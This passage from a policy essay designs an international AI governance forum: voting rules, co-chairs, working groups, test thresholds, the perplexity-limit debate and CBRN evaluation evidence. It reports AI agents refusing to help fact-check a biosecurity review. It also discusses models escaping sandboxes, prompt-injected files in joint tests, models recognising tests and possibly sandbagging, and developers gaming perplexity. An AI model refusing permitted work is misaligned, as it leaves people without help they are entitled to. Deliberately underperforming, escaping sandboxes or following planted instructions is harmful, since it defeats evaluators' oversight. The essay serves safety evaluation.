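Morse and colleagues argue that leaving out the leading AI countries would seriously damage a body's credibility. They recommend a norm of electing those countries rather than a formal right to a seat. A norm is easier to adjust when the technology spreads, but it gives less assurance to a government deciding whether to join. The International Atomic Energy Agency uses an intermediate rule, under which the outgoing board designates some members of the next one from among the states most advanced in nuclear technology. Those seats can therefore go to different states as the technology spreads.

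The forum could give a seat to any member whose developers had trained or released a frontier model in the past three years. The charter would need to define "frontier model" so that a country could not qualify just by relabelling a weaker model, and a working group could keep the definition up to date.

A government can leave the council even if its seat is guaranteed. On 8 January 2026 the US Treasury notified the Green Climate Fund that the United States was leaving the fund and would vacate its board seat immediately (Green Climate Fund, 2026). Only parties to the UN climate convention, which the US was also leaving, can sit on the board. By June the board again had twelve members from developed countries, none of them American. The forum should avoid making its seats depend on membership of another treaty, and its quorum should not require any particular state to attend.

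### Rank and staff

The design calls for ministers or heads of government on the council. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports that the UN Dialogue's first session drew more than 60 ministers and delegations from 163 countries. But the Dialogue is a two-day event held once a year, so this turnout doesn't show whether ministers would take part in the council's regular work.

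On the Green Climate Fund's board, Nicaragua's member is a minister and Georgia's is a first deputy minister, but none of the twelve developed-country members is a minister. Most are senior advisers, deputy directors or heads of division. Officials of that rank may be senior enough to approve a fund's projects, but they would need to ask for instructions before voting on a limit for a domestic AI company, so the real decision would be made outside the council. The Financial Stability Board solves part of this problem by asking for central bank governors, heads of regulators and deputy finance ministers, or their immediate deputies.

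Ministers could meet twice a year and named deputies every month. Deputies would settle as much as they could, but could vote only with written authority from their minister. Without that requirement, ministers would probably stop coming after the first few meetings.

Small states struggle instead to find enough people to read the papers. Britain lists seven advisers for its member of the climate fund's board and four more for the alternate, who is also British. Kenya and Georgia each list one adviser for their member. Italy also lists only one, so the numbers do not simply follow wealth, but Italy can call on a large finance ministry when it needs more help.

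An AI forum would strain small delegations further because its papers would include technical evaluations. Sharing a seat helps, since two countries can divide the subjects between them. The forum could also pay an analyst for each of the six groups of developing countries that the climate fund uses. If the analysts cost as much as Financial Stability Board staff, all six would add about 2.2 million Swiss francs a year to the budget. They should answer to the countries in their group, because analysts who worked for the secretariat would be checking their own employer's drafts.

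### What a co-chair controls

A chair's influence comes mostly from setting the agenda, choosing the draft, managing the time and declaring that consensus exists or has failed. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) gives the co-chairs of the UN Dialogue the first two of these tasks, since they identify the main topics and draft the summary.

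El Salvador and Estonia used both powers in 2026. In a letter published by the United Nations (2026), they named eight people, chosen from 366 expressions of interest, to help lead the discussions on four themes. Each theme had a minister and someone from outside government, and three of the four ministers came from developing countries. The eight opened the sessions and helped finish the programmes and record the main points, so El Salvador and Estonia had chosen who would frame the debate.

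The co-chairs then decided what the governments had in common. They observed four areas of "emerging convergence", according to the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, beginning with AI's promise for sustainable development and the gaps in infrastructure, computing power and skills. A different pair could have heard the same speeches and put safety first.

At the Green Climate Fund, co-chairs have more formal power because they control the move from consensus to a vote. Under the rules annexed to the Fund's *Report of the twenty-third meeting of the Board* (2019), the co-chairs consult all members and alternates, then decide jointly whether "all efforts at reaching consensus" have failed. They must consider how much consultation has taken place, whether earlier meetings discussed the matter, how many members still object and whether the decision is urgent. If they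 decide that consensus has failed, they must put to the vote the version of the draft that they judge most members supported.

A dispute in 2021 showed how much depends on that first ruling. The board was divided over a framework for measuring the results of its projects, as Bose (2021) described in *Green Fund Board wrangles over decision-making procedures*, written for the advocacy group Third World Network. The American member asked the co-chairs, from France and Mexico, to rule on whether consensus had failed. They set up a group of six members to negotiate, and after it reported back they ruled that there was still room for agreement. Developed countries objected because they wanted a vote on the framework.

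Under the rules, an objection to a ruling goes to the board, and the ruling stands if four-fifths of those voting support it. The fund's lawyers thought this applied to any ruling. Developing countries thought it applied only when the co-chairs had declared that consensus was exhausted, because the procedure was supposed to prevent a rush to a vote. The co-chairs followed the lawyers. Twelve members supported the ruling, eight opposed it and four abstained, so support was well short of four-fifths.

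But the rules did not cover what happened if a ruling to keep talking failed to win confirmation. The six negotiators went back to work and settled the framework on the last day. The forum's charter should specify which rulings members can challenge and what happens if a challenge succeeds.

### When shared chairing is real

Co-chairs share power when neither can act alone on important decisions. The climate fund meets this standard for starting a vote, because both co-chairs must agree that consensus has failed. The Financial Stability Board's regional groups also have equal chairs, but the groups cannot adopt the board's standards, so the non-member chair gains little more than a platform. A council could have the same weakness if the Southern co-chair presided over every second meeting while the Northern co-chair's ministry wrote the drafts.

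Staff can weaken both co-chairs at once. UN officials did the initial analysis of the 366 expressions of interest, and the climate fund's lawyers provided the interpretation of the rules that caused so much trouble in 2021. Each of the forum's co-chairs should therefore have a small office with its own legal adviser and drafter, and both should sign the agenda and every draft before it goes to members.

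Joint control also lets either chair stall. The charter could give the two chairs, say, 30 days to agree on whether to call a vote. After that, any eight members, including at least three from each side, could put the question to the council.

### Choosing and rotating the co-chairs

The president of the General Assembly appoints a new pair of co-chairs for each session of the Dialogue, one from the North and one from the South. The UN's scientific panel and the Green Climate Fund's board elect their own co-chairs, also one from each side. Appointment is quick, but it depends on an outsider's judgement, and the forum would have no obvious person to make the choice. If the whole council elected both chairs, the North could help choose the South's representative, so it would be better for each constituency to elect its own.

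Replacing both co-chairs at once is risky when the work is about to get harder. The Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that the ambassadors of Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea took over as co-chairs on 16 October 2026. Besides running the session in May, they have to hold talks among governments to agree "common understandings" on priorities for AI governance, whereas their predecessors only had to summarise a discussion.

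Under the June 2025 draft of the rules (United Nations, 2025), separate facilitators would have led talks on a full resolution on AI governance. The final version called only for common understandings, to be negotiated by the second pair of co-chairs. In the forum, the co-chairs' two-year terms would begin in alternate years, so that one chair always had a year's experience.

Small countries can serve as co-chairs, and they may be more acceptable to both Washington and Beijing than a larger power. In the United Nations' *Opening of the Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, El Salvador's ambassador called the work an honour but said, "It's not easy to organize something for the first time". Saint Kitts and Nevis has only about 50,000 people, so how it does in 2027 will help show how much a very small state can manage with UN support.

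### When consensus fails

The Green Climate Fund could at first decide only by consensus. In 2014 developed countries asked for votes in proportion to financial contributions, which developing countries rejected. By 2019 several donors were making new money conditional on a voting rule. That July the board adopted a rule that ended the single-country veto, soon after the United States had intervened against a Chinese bid for funding, according to Climate Home News' *UN fund removes veto power over climate projects*.

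Bose (2019) reports in *Intense discussions at GCF Board prior to adoption of decision on voting* that the co-chairs first proposed requiring two-thirds of the members voting overall and two-thirds on each side. The United States wanted 75% of the board, while China and France preferred a lower threshold. Egypt wanted any three members from one side to be able to block a policy decision. Eight members negotiated until about three in the morning.

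Under their compromise, a decision passes if four-fifths of the members present and voting support it, unless four or more developed-country members or four or more developing-country members vote against it. Four is midway between Egypt's three and the five that could have blocked a decision under the co-chairs' proposal. Africa, Asia-Pacific and Latin America each have three seats, so Egypt's version would have let any one of them block a decision alone, while the final rule requires at least one more vote from another region.

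The forum could adopt this rule or a simpler one. With 24 seats and every member voting for or against, the options work out as follows:

- **Majority in each constituency:** at least 7 of 12 must agree on both sides, so a decision can pass with 14 votes, and six votes on one side can block it.
- **Two-thirds in each constituency:** at least 8 of 12 must agree on both sides, which makes 16 votes, and five on one side can block.
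- **Four-fifths of all seats:** four-fifths of 24 is 19.2, so a decision needs 20 votes, and any five members can block it.
- **The Green Climate Fund's rule:** a decision also needs 20 votes, but four members can block it if they are all on the same side.

The table applies these rules to five possible votes on a threshold, with the United States in the Northern constituency and China in the Southern one.

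| For–against | Who votes against | Majority on each side | Two-thirds on each side | Four-fifths of all seats | Green Climate Fund rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22–2 | United States and China | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| 20–4 | Four Southern members | Passes | Passes | Passes | Fails |
| 19–5 | Three Northern, two Southern | Passes | Passes | Fails | Fails |
| 18–6 | Six Southern members | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails |
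| 14–10 | Five on each side | Passes | Fails | Fails | Fails |

A simple majority on each side is the easiest of the four rules to satisfy. Any decision with 20 votes has at least eight on each side, so whatever passes by four-fifths also passes by the two constituency rules. The simple majority rule favours governments that want the council to act, and it protects a bloc only if at least half its members vote together.

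Requiring four-fifths of all seats would let five governments with large AI industries block a threshold together, even if they came from both constituencies. Under the climate fund's rule, a disciplined group of four within one constituency could block it, so China would need only three Southern allies and the United States only three Northern ones.

It does little for the poorest countries. Liberia's member pointed out in 2019 that the least developed countries had only one seat, so blocking a decision would take them four times the effort. Giving them three of the twelve Southern seats would help more than any change to the voting threshold, but another group would have to give up two of its own.

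A two-thirds majority on each side is probably the best voting rule for the forum. Ten objecting members could then block a threshold, but a mixed group of five could not. The charter should require consensus for some matters, such as changes to the voting rule, as the climate fund does. The fund also requires consensus to confirm senior appointments after a secret ballot, so one member can still hold up an appointment. The forum could avoid this by letting the ballot decide.

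None of these rules solves the problem in the table's first row. If the United States and China both vote against a threshold for frontier models, it passes 22–2 but may change nothing in the laboratories where it matters most. The council has no treaty power to make them comply. Morse and colleagues would let any state add a footnote of dissent to the scientific panel's report. The forum could go further and require a member that rejected a threshold to publish its reasons within 60 days and explain how it would control the same risk. The two governments could still refuse, but other states would have something specific to question them about.

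### The objection that this is too slow

A council with two chairs and 24 ministers may act too slowly to keep up with AI. After its 2014 dispute over voting, the Green Climate Fund took five years to adopt a rule. Morse and colleagues suggested three council meetings a year, about four months apart. At the fastest rate in the UN panel's report, the length of software tasks that AI agents can handle would double between meetings.

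Deciding in writing can save time. The climate fund's board adopted three decisions this way between its February and July meetings in 2019, but they were routine, such as accrediting observers and extending the terms of an advisory group's members. The fallback vote does not normally apply to written decisions, so the method is useful for correcting a test but not for settling a dispute about one.

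Morse and colleagues' rule for the scientific panel's report is more useful. The experts' text would stand unless two-thirds of the council voted to change its wording. The forum could treat technical updates the same way. If a working group revised a test within limits the council had already approved, the revision would take effect after 60 days unless two-thirds of the council voted to change it.

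An executive committee could handle matters that need negotiation between meetings. The Financial Stability Board has a steering committee for this purpose, and the climate fund has relied on small groups when its full board could not agree. Four members from each side wrote the fund's 2019 voting rule, and three from each side settled the 2021 dispute. The main danger of this method is that states excluded from the group may not see a decision until it is finished. Neither of the fund's groups included a least developed country.

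The forum's committee could have eight members: the two co-chairs and three others from each side. One Southern place would go to a least developed country, and the United States and China would have places if they joined. The committee could prepare drafts and approve minor changes, but it would have to send every decision to the full council within two days. Any four council members could then suspend a decision until the next monthly meeting of deputies, except in emergencies, which need a separate rule.

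## How a working group turns evidence into a test and a threshold

Before the council can vote on a threshold, a working group has to write the test it is based on. All four groups could follow the same eight steps. The table applies these steps to the earlier example of a limit on sandbox escapes, and the details it adds are also invented.

| Step | Example |
|---|---|
| Choose members and declare interests | Twelve voting experts, none of whom works for a frontier developer |
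| State the harm | An agent breaks into computers that belong to someone other than its developer |
| Pick a measurable proxy | How often an agent leaves a standard sandbox when its task is easier to finish outside |
| Write the test | 400 trials, with fixed tools, a fixed computing budget and a definition of "leaving" |
| Run it in several laboratories | Three safety institutes test the same model without seeing one another's results |
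| Set the threshold and the action | Above one escape in a hundred trials, the developer may test the model only on machines with no internet connection |
| Adopt it | The council votes, and members change their own rules |
| Set an expiry date | The test lapses after 12 months unless the group renews it |

### Members and their interests

Many of the people who understand frontier models best work for the companies that build them or own shares in those companies. A working group that excluded them would miss flaws that any developer could point out, but giving them votes would let them write rules for their own employers. They could propose tasks and answer questions, but only experts from safety institutes and universities who had published their funding and shareholdings would vote.

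The people who mark the results can have conflicts of interest as well. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) recommends in a checklist that researchers document their markers' language skills, expertise, pay and conflicts of interest. A working group could require the same of every laboratory that runs its tests.

Governments may also quarrel over who appoints a group's leaders. This happened in July 2026 at the UN's Global Mechanism, a permanent forum on cybersecurity with two thematic groups. UNIDIR's *Global Mechanism on ICTs in the Context of International Security*, a set of meeting summaries from the UN's disarmament research institute, reports that the chair chose Australia and Egypt to lead the group on emerging threats to critical infrastructure, and Malaysia and the Netherlands to lead the group on the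 skills and institutions needed to protect it. Most delegations welcomed the choice, but some, including Nicaragua and Venezuela, wanted all member states to elect the leaders or approve them by consensus. Some states also objected to the accreditation of outside organisations, and others complained that these objections deprived the mechanism of expertise.

The chair has since set up a pool of experts to support the two groups. The groups report to the plenary, where all states decide by consensus, so a single government can block any recommendation. The forum's working groups would instead report to a smaller council that can vote. The council should be able to accept a test or send it back with reasons, but not rewrite individual tasks, because ministers would then be negotiating over details they do not understand.

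### The harm and the proxy

The group should describe a harm specifically enough that two people would agree on whether it had happened. "An agent breaks into computers that belong to someone other than its developer" is specific enough, but "loss of control" is too vague. Since nobody wants to cause the harm in order to measure it, the group then needs a proxy that is safe to measure and that rises and falls with the danger.

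In *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) worked on the similar problem of deciding which uses of computing power count as making AI more capable. They wanted a definition that experts could apply without much disagreement and that would hold up even if companies relabelled their work to avoid it. They preferred to include some harmless activities rather than miss dangerous ones.

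By these standards the sandbox proxy is good but imperfect. Experts would rarely disagree about a result, because logs show whether an agent reached an outside machine. But a developer could train its model to behave well only in the standard sandbox, so the group would have to keep some sandbox designs secret and replace them regularly.

### Three joint testing exercises

The international network of safety institutes has tried running the same tests in several countries. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) dates the network's first two joint exercises to November 2024 and February 2025. Singapore, Japan and Britain led the February exercise, which measured how well models follow safety rules in different languages, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). The full report, *Improving Methodologies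 for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026), has chapters on nine languages, including Cantonese, Kiswahili and Telugu.

The third exercise, which the network published in July 2025, tested agents. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how eight countries and the European Commission carried it out. In the part that Singapore led, two models each attempted 156 tasks in English and eight other languages. In some tasks, a user told the agent to commit fraud or obtain private information. In others, the user's request was harmless, but a file or web page the agent had to read contained a malicious instruction. People marked each attempt as a pass or a fail, and two other models marked the same attempts separately.

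The larger model passed between 33% and 57% of the tasks, depending on the language, and the smaller one between 14% and 35%. These figures would be a poor basis for a threshold because they combine safety with competence. An agent failed if it carried out a fraud, refused a harmless request or could not use its tools. In English, the agent failed about 30% of the harmless tasks because it was unable to complete them. A developer could therefore raise its pass rate just by making the model better at using tools. A working group would need separate scores for harmful actions, needless refusals and technical failures.

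The model judges were unreliable. The better one disagreed with the human markers on 15% to 36% of attempts, depending on the language, and the other on 23% to 41%. Disagreement was highest in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. The judges were usually too lenient. In one task the user told an agent to move money out of stolen accounts, and the judges classified the request as benign. But in Mandarin Chinese, both judges were stricter than the human markers.

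The human markers also disagreed. Some thought an agent could send personal data to a doctor without anonymising it, and others considered that a leak. When a case was unclear, some markers chose pass or fail anyway, while others recorded that neither applied. Each model ran only once in each language, and a difference of two percentage points was about three tasks. Seah and colleagues therefore relied more on patterns of behaviour than on exact rates.

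A working group can avoid some of this by agreeing how to handle the ambiguous tasks before anyone runs the test. It should also have laboratories mark a sample of one another's results, as Australia, Japan and South Korea did with Singapore's English results. Until model judges improve, a worldwide threshold will need human markers in every language it covers, and paying them will be a large part of the cost.

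### Why a low score proves little

A score on a capability test is usually a lower bound on what a model can do. A model that fails a dangerous task may still be capable of it with a better prompt, more time or different tools.

In the cybersecurity part of the same exercise, Britain, Australia and the EU's AI Office measured how much test conditions affect results. They gave two open models hacking puzzles from two public collections, Cybench and the easier Intercode, and varied one condition at a time. Neither changing the prompt nor removing individual tools had a significant effect. Doubling the computing budget barely improved one model's success rate, even though the model had used up its entire budget on 81% of the Cybench tasks it failed.

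The test conditions probably did not understate those two models' abilities by much. That may not be true of stronger agents, which can make use of far more time. A working group could turn the finding into a rule that testers keep doubling the budget until the score stops rising, and report the highest score.

The number of attempts matters more. On Intercode, one model solved 45 of the 79 tasks in some of its ten attempts but not in others. A criminal who can try repeatedly needs only one success. If a model solves a task 10% of the time and its attempts are independent, it has a 65% chance of solving it at least once in ten tries. For harms where a criminal can keep trying, the test should count a task as solved if any attempt succeeds.

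Poorly built tools can also lower a score. The simulated GitHub search in Singapore's tests did not accept a search format that works on the real site, so agents that used it made no progress. Such agents might do better in the real world than in the test.

Seah and colleagues also found at least seven cases in the English tasks in which an agent seemed to recognize that its surroundings were simulated. One agent created a fake identity for a social security application and described the job as an exercise. It may have behaved worse because it thought nothing was real. A model that recognizes a test could also behave better than usual, or deliberately do badly to hide an ability, and a low score would then be falsely reassuring.

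Contaminated data usually distorts the result in the opposite direction. If the test questions were in the model's training data, the model may reproduce the answers, and its score will be too high. The group therefore needs new, unpublished tasks and should keep some of them secret even after the test is in use.

### How many tasks are enough

Suppose a working group has written 100 hacking tasks and has decided that developers may not release a model that can solve half of such tasks. A model solves 44. The 100 tasks are only a sample of those the group could have written, so the model's true success rate may be higher or lower than 44%. A Wilson interval is a standard way to calculate the range of plausible rates. If the model solves a proportion *p* of *n* tasks, the ends of the interval are

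$$\frac{p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}$$

where *z* is 1.96 for 95% confidence. For 44 out of 100, the interval runs from about 35% to 54%. It includes 50%, so the test has not shown that the model is below the threshold. If the model solves 176 of 400 tasks, its success rate is still 44%, but the interval narrows to between 39% and 49%. The group can then conclude that the model is below the threshold.

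Whether the developer can release the model after the smaller test depends on who has the burden of proof:

| Tasks solved | 95% interval | If the developer must prove the model is below 50% | If the group must prove it is above 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 44 of 100 | 35–54% | No release | Release |
| 176 of 400 | 39–49% | Release | Release |
| 56 of 100 | 46–65% | No release | Release |
| 224 of 400 | 51–61% | No release | No release |

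The burden of proof also affects how large a test the developer will want. If developers have to prove that a model is below the threshold, one whose model has a true success rate of 44% will want a large test. The model would pass only about a quarter of the time with 100 tasks, but about two-thirds of the time with 400. If the working group has to prove that a model is above the threshold, a small test helps the developer of a more dangerous model. A model with a true success rate of 56% would escape the restriction about three-quarters of the time with 100 tasks.

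For weapons and cyberattacks, the developer should have the burden of proof. A mistaken release may be irreversible, especially if the developer publishes the model's weights (the numbers that make it work). A mistaken restriction delays a product until someone runs a larger test. Where the harm is slower and governments can correct it, it may be better to put the burden on whoever wants the restriction.

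The sandbox rule needs many more trials than its wording suggests. A model that never escapes in 100 trials could still have a true escape rate of up to 3.7%. The upper end of the interval falls below 1% only after 381 trials without an escape, so the example specifies 400.

These intervals cover only sampling error, and they assume that the tasks are a fair selection and are marked correctly. Running the same 100 tasks four times reduces uncertainty less than running 400 different tasks once. In the network's cyber tests, the uncertainty stopped shrinking noticeably after about five attempts at each task. A model judge that mismarks about 15% of answers could easily hide the difference between 44% and 50%.

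### Adopting a threshold and filing a difference

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) has updated technical standards for decades without giving any single member a veto. Under Article 90 of its founding treaty, the Chicago Convention of 1944, a standard needs the votes of two-thirds of its council. The council then sends the standard to all member states, and it takes effect after three months, or longer if the council decides, unless a majority of members register disapproval.

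A state that cannot or will not comply with a standard can file a difference. Article 38 requires it to notify ICAO immediately of how its own rules differ. When the council amends a standard, a state that does not intend to change its rules has 60 days from adoption to give notice. ICAO must then inform all the other members.

The forum could use a similar procedure. A member that disagreed with the sandbox threshold might file a difference stating that it would allow two escapes in a hundred trials instead of one. Other governments would know what that member allowed its developers to do, and the remaining members could still adopt the stricter rule. If the charter lacked treaty force, the duty to file would be only a political commitment.

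Aviation also gives states a practical reason to comply. Under Article 33 of the convention, members must recognise one another's aircraft and crew certificates, but only if the requirements behind them meet ICAO's minimum standards. Other states could therefore refuse aircraft from a country with lax rules. AI has no equivalent yet, and people can use a foreign model over the internet without anyone checking a certificate. If filing a difference has no consequences, the states with the most to lose from a threshold will all file one.

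Each threshold also needs an expiry date because a test becomes less useful as models approach the highest possible score. The newsletter Understanding AI describes how this happened with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for language models. When it came out in 2020, the best model scored 43.9%. GPT-4 had reached 86.4% by 2023, and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% in 2025. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model that answers correctly can hardly score above 93%. If a group had set a threshold of 95%, no model would have triggered it, however capable.

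The charter has to specify what happens to a restriction when the test behind it expires. If the restriction expired too, a member could end it just by delaying the test's renewal. It would be safer to keep restrictions in place for another six months while the group writes a replacement test.

### The dispute over a single yardstick

Writing a separate test for every harm takes time, and a group can only test for dangers it has thought of. In November 2026, OpenAI suggested a more general measure. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers use perplexity to compare their models and to inform shared safety standards.

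Developers first train a language model to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word, in a very large body of text. This stage is called pretraining. To measure perplexity, they give the model text that it has not seen before and record the probability *p* that it assigned to each token that actually came next. Over *N* tokens,

$$\text{log-perplexity} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i$$

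Developers also call this number the pretraining loss, and a lower value means better prediction. At a loss of 0.7, the model typically gives the correct token a probability of about one half.

Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, quotes the main passage of Pachocki's proposal. Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" when log-perplexity reaches about 0.68 to 0.7, but does not know what they will be. He also expects models to become more aware of when someone is testing them. Under his proposal, developers would therefore agree not to cross a common limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, until they had reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour.

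Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, took up the idea on 30 November in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, they called perplexity the "closest approximation of model IQ" but did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rule. A working group would have to supply these details before the council could vote.

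The proposal is attractive partly because pretraining has sped up so much. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed OpenAI's figures for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that. A fall from 0.70 to 0.68 would have taken about 11 months at the old rate but would take about seven weeks at the new one, much less than the time between two meetings of the council's ministers.

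Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He welcomed the data and published Anthropic's own, but argued that loss has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit. The most serious is that it doesn't account for reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn from feedback to solve problems and write code. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, points to two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), adds a comparison from Kaplan's reply. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored only 137, so a limit on loss could have blocked the weaker model and allowed the stronger one.

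OpenAI's figures support Kaplan on this point. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that the figures show little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. A forum that tracked only perplexity would have missed most of OpenAI's progress in that period.

Kaplan's second objection is that developers could easily cheat by making the loss look worse without weakening the model. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the extreme example of a model that never produces the letter Z. The model could be highly capable, but it would have infinite perplexity because it would give a probability of zero to every token containing a Z. An auditor would spot this trick immediately, but to catch subtler ones, auditors would have to read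 the developer's training code and data, and perhaps train the model further to bring out abilities the developer had hidden.

Even honest developers could get figures that are not comparable. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their perplexity per token. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 1,000, but one splits it into 1,300 tokens and the other into 1,600. Their log-perplexities would be 0.77 and 0.63, so only the second would cross a limit of 0.68. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead would fix this. An independent body should also choose the text, because OpenAI's published figures come from a test on its own code, which other companies could not use without seeing it.

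The third objection is that if the forum limited only pretraining, companies would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to make models pursue the wrong goals. 凤凰网 reports that Anthropic has evidence that flawed reinforcement learning environments contributed to some recent incidents. Alongside loss, Kaplan would track a model's overall capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research.

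Kaplan has an interest in the outcome, since a crude limit per token would have put Anthropic's models closer to the line than OpenAI's. But Larsen and colleagues, who work for neither company, raise similar problems. They also warn that researchers would keep finding better training methods while the limit was in force. A company could then use all those methods at once and catch up quickly if it broke the limit or the forum relaxed it. They still think a perplexity limit would be better than none, provided a reasonable third party judged compliance.

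The main alternatives have weaknesses too. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* combines the results of many tests into one capability scale, which does reflect reinforcement learning. The scale can rank models, but a one-point rise may matter much more at one level than at another. Computing power is easier to count, but 凤凰网 reports that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some at the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. Stauffacher's proposed binding core, which starts at 10²⁶, would not have covered them.

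A working group cannot use a general measure such as perplexity to determine whether a model can help someone build a weapon, so the separate tests are still needed. But the forum could use perplexity to decide when to run them. It could require a developer to notify the working groups whenever a newly pretrained model improved on the company's previous best score by 0.02 on an independent set of texts. The developer would then have to run the groups' tests before using the model for its own research. At OpenAI's recent pace, this would happen about eight times a year. The same duty would apply when a model's overall capability rose sharply after reinforcement learning, so that models like o3 were covered. A developer that manipulated its perplexity score would avoid only the early round of tests, because its model would still have to pass the usual ones before release.

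## Tests and thresholds for CBRN weapons and cyberattacks

The CBRN and cyber groups would each publish a standard that developers must meet before they release a frontier model, but would keep the test tasks in a restricted annex. The council should set up these two groups first, because governments already agree most about these dangers.

### Common ground among rivals

Engineered viruses and malware can spread across borders, and no government gains when terrorists or criminals acquire either. *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026), from the Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP), lists cyber escalation and help with biological and chemical weapons among four dangers that recur in national policies. In May 2026, Bessent said that Washington and Beijing would set up a protocol to keep the most advanced models away from terrorists. The Future Society's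 *Facing the Stakes of AI Together* (2026) reports that participants at a London roundtable discussed CBRN threats and offensive hacking as candidates for international prohibitions.

States agree on less about cyberattacks than about CBRN weapons. Treaties already forbid biological and chemical weapons to the states that have joined them, so a CBRN standard can cover a government's own models as well as a company's. But many governments run hacking units they don't intend to give up. The cyber group should therefore limit its standard to the spread of hacking ability outside governments and to AI agents that attack on their own. If it tried to restrict what intelligence agencies do, it would probably lose the United States and China.

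### Evidence about weapons

Knowledge tests, in which a model answers questions written by specialists, are the least expensive source of evidence and take little time. Frontier models already outperform experts on several of these tests, so a high score no longer distinguishes one frontier model from another. A low score is still useful because it can let evaluators skip the more expensive tests for a weaker model.

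In expert red-teaming, specialists try to get a model to give the help an attacker would need, including by evading its safeguards. They can follow up on a vague answer and judge whether a plan would work, which a fixed set of questions cannot do. But the result depends on the specialists, so two teams may reach different conclusions about the same model.

A controlled uplift trial measures the harm more directly by randomly assigning people to work with or without AI and comparing how many succeed. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest public trial of this kind in a biology laboratory. Between June and August 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience spent up to 39 four-hour sessions on five tasks that modelled the production of a virus. All could use the internet, and 77 could also use frontier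 models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions.

Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core tasks, against five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Because so few succeeded, the result is imprecise. The 95% interval for the ratio between the two rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI could have cut the success rate by three-quarters or more than doubled it. People with AI got further on average, and more of them reached 21 of the 22 intermediate stages the researchers tracked. Yet both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

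Results are very different for tasks done on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) reports that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet on eight sets of biosecurity problems. Novices with AI also beat experts on three of the four sets that had an expert comparison. The models alone often did better than the novices using them, which suggests that the novices were not using the models as effectively as they could.

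One explanation for the gap is tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people acquire only by doing laboratory work. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) found that tacit knowledge explained only part of the gap. They re-examined the notebooks and AI transcripts from the 2025 trial for one task that began with planning on a computer. The original analysis counted 56 people with AI as having passed the planning step, and only 12 of them finished the task, a success rate of 21% in the hands-on part. But only 29 of the 56 had used a plan that could have worked, so the rate may have been 41%.

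The models had often given wrong advice, but Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes. The 41% may be too high, since people who planned well may also have been better in the laboratory. Even so, the 2025 result gives little reason to feel reassured about current models. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026) adds that the simplest route to misuse requires only basic laboratory skills.

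Laboratory trials are too slow to use for every release decision. Participants in the 2025 trial finished in August, but the results came out the following February, and by then developers had newer models. The CBRN group could instead require knowledge tests and red-teaming for every frontier model, and commission a laboratory trial about once a year to check whether these methods still predict what people can do in practice.

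The trial would also have to be larger. If the developer had to show that its model did not double novices' chance of success, the mid-2025 models would have failed. Slightly fewer people succeeded with AI than without it, but the interval extends to 2.62. With success rates this low, a model that made no difference would need a trial of about 460 people per group, six times the size of the 2025 trial, to have an 80% chance of passing. Counting intermediate stages, which many more participants reach, would reduce the number of participants needed.

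Both studies concern biology. Chemical weapons could have similar tests, but nuclear weapons need a different arrangement. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, nuclear-weapon states promise not to help other states build nuclear weapons, and sharing detailed test questions and model answers could come close to breaking that promise. Those states should run the AI tests for nuclear weapons themselves and give the forum only the verdict.

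Restrictions can also hinder legitimate research. In *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk*, Turner (2026) describes asking AI agents to fact-check a review of biosecurity tests. Nearly every model refused at some point because of the subject, and Turner finished the checking by hand. Any restriction on biology should therefore provide a way for vetted researchers to get access.

### Developers' own thresholds

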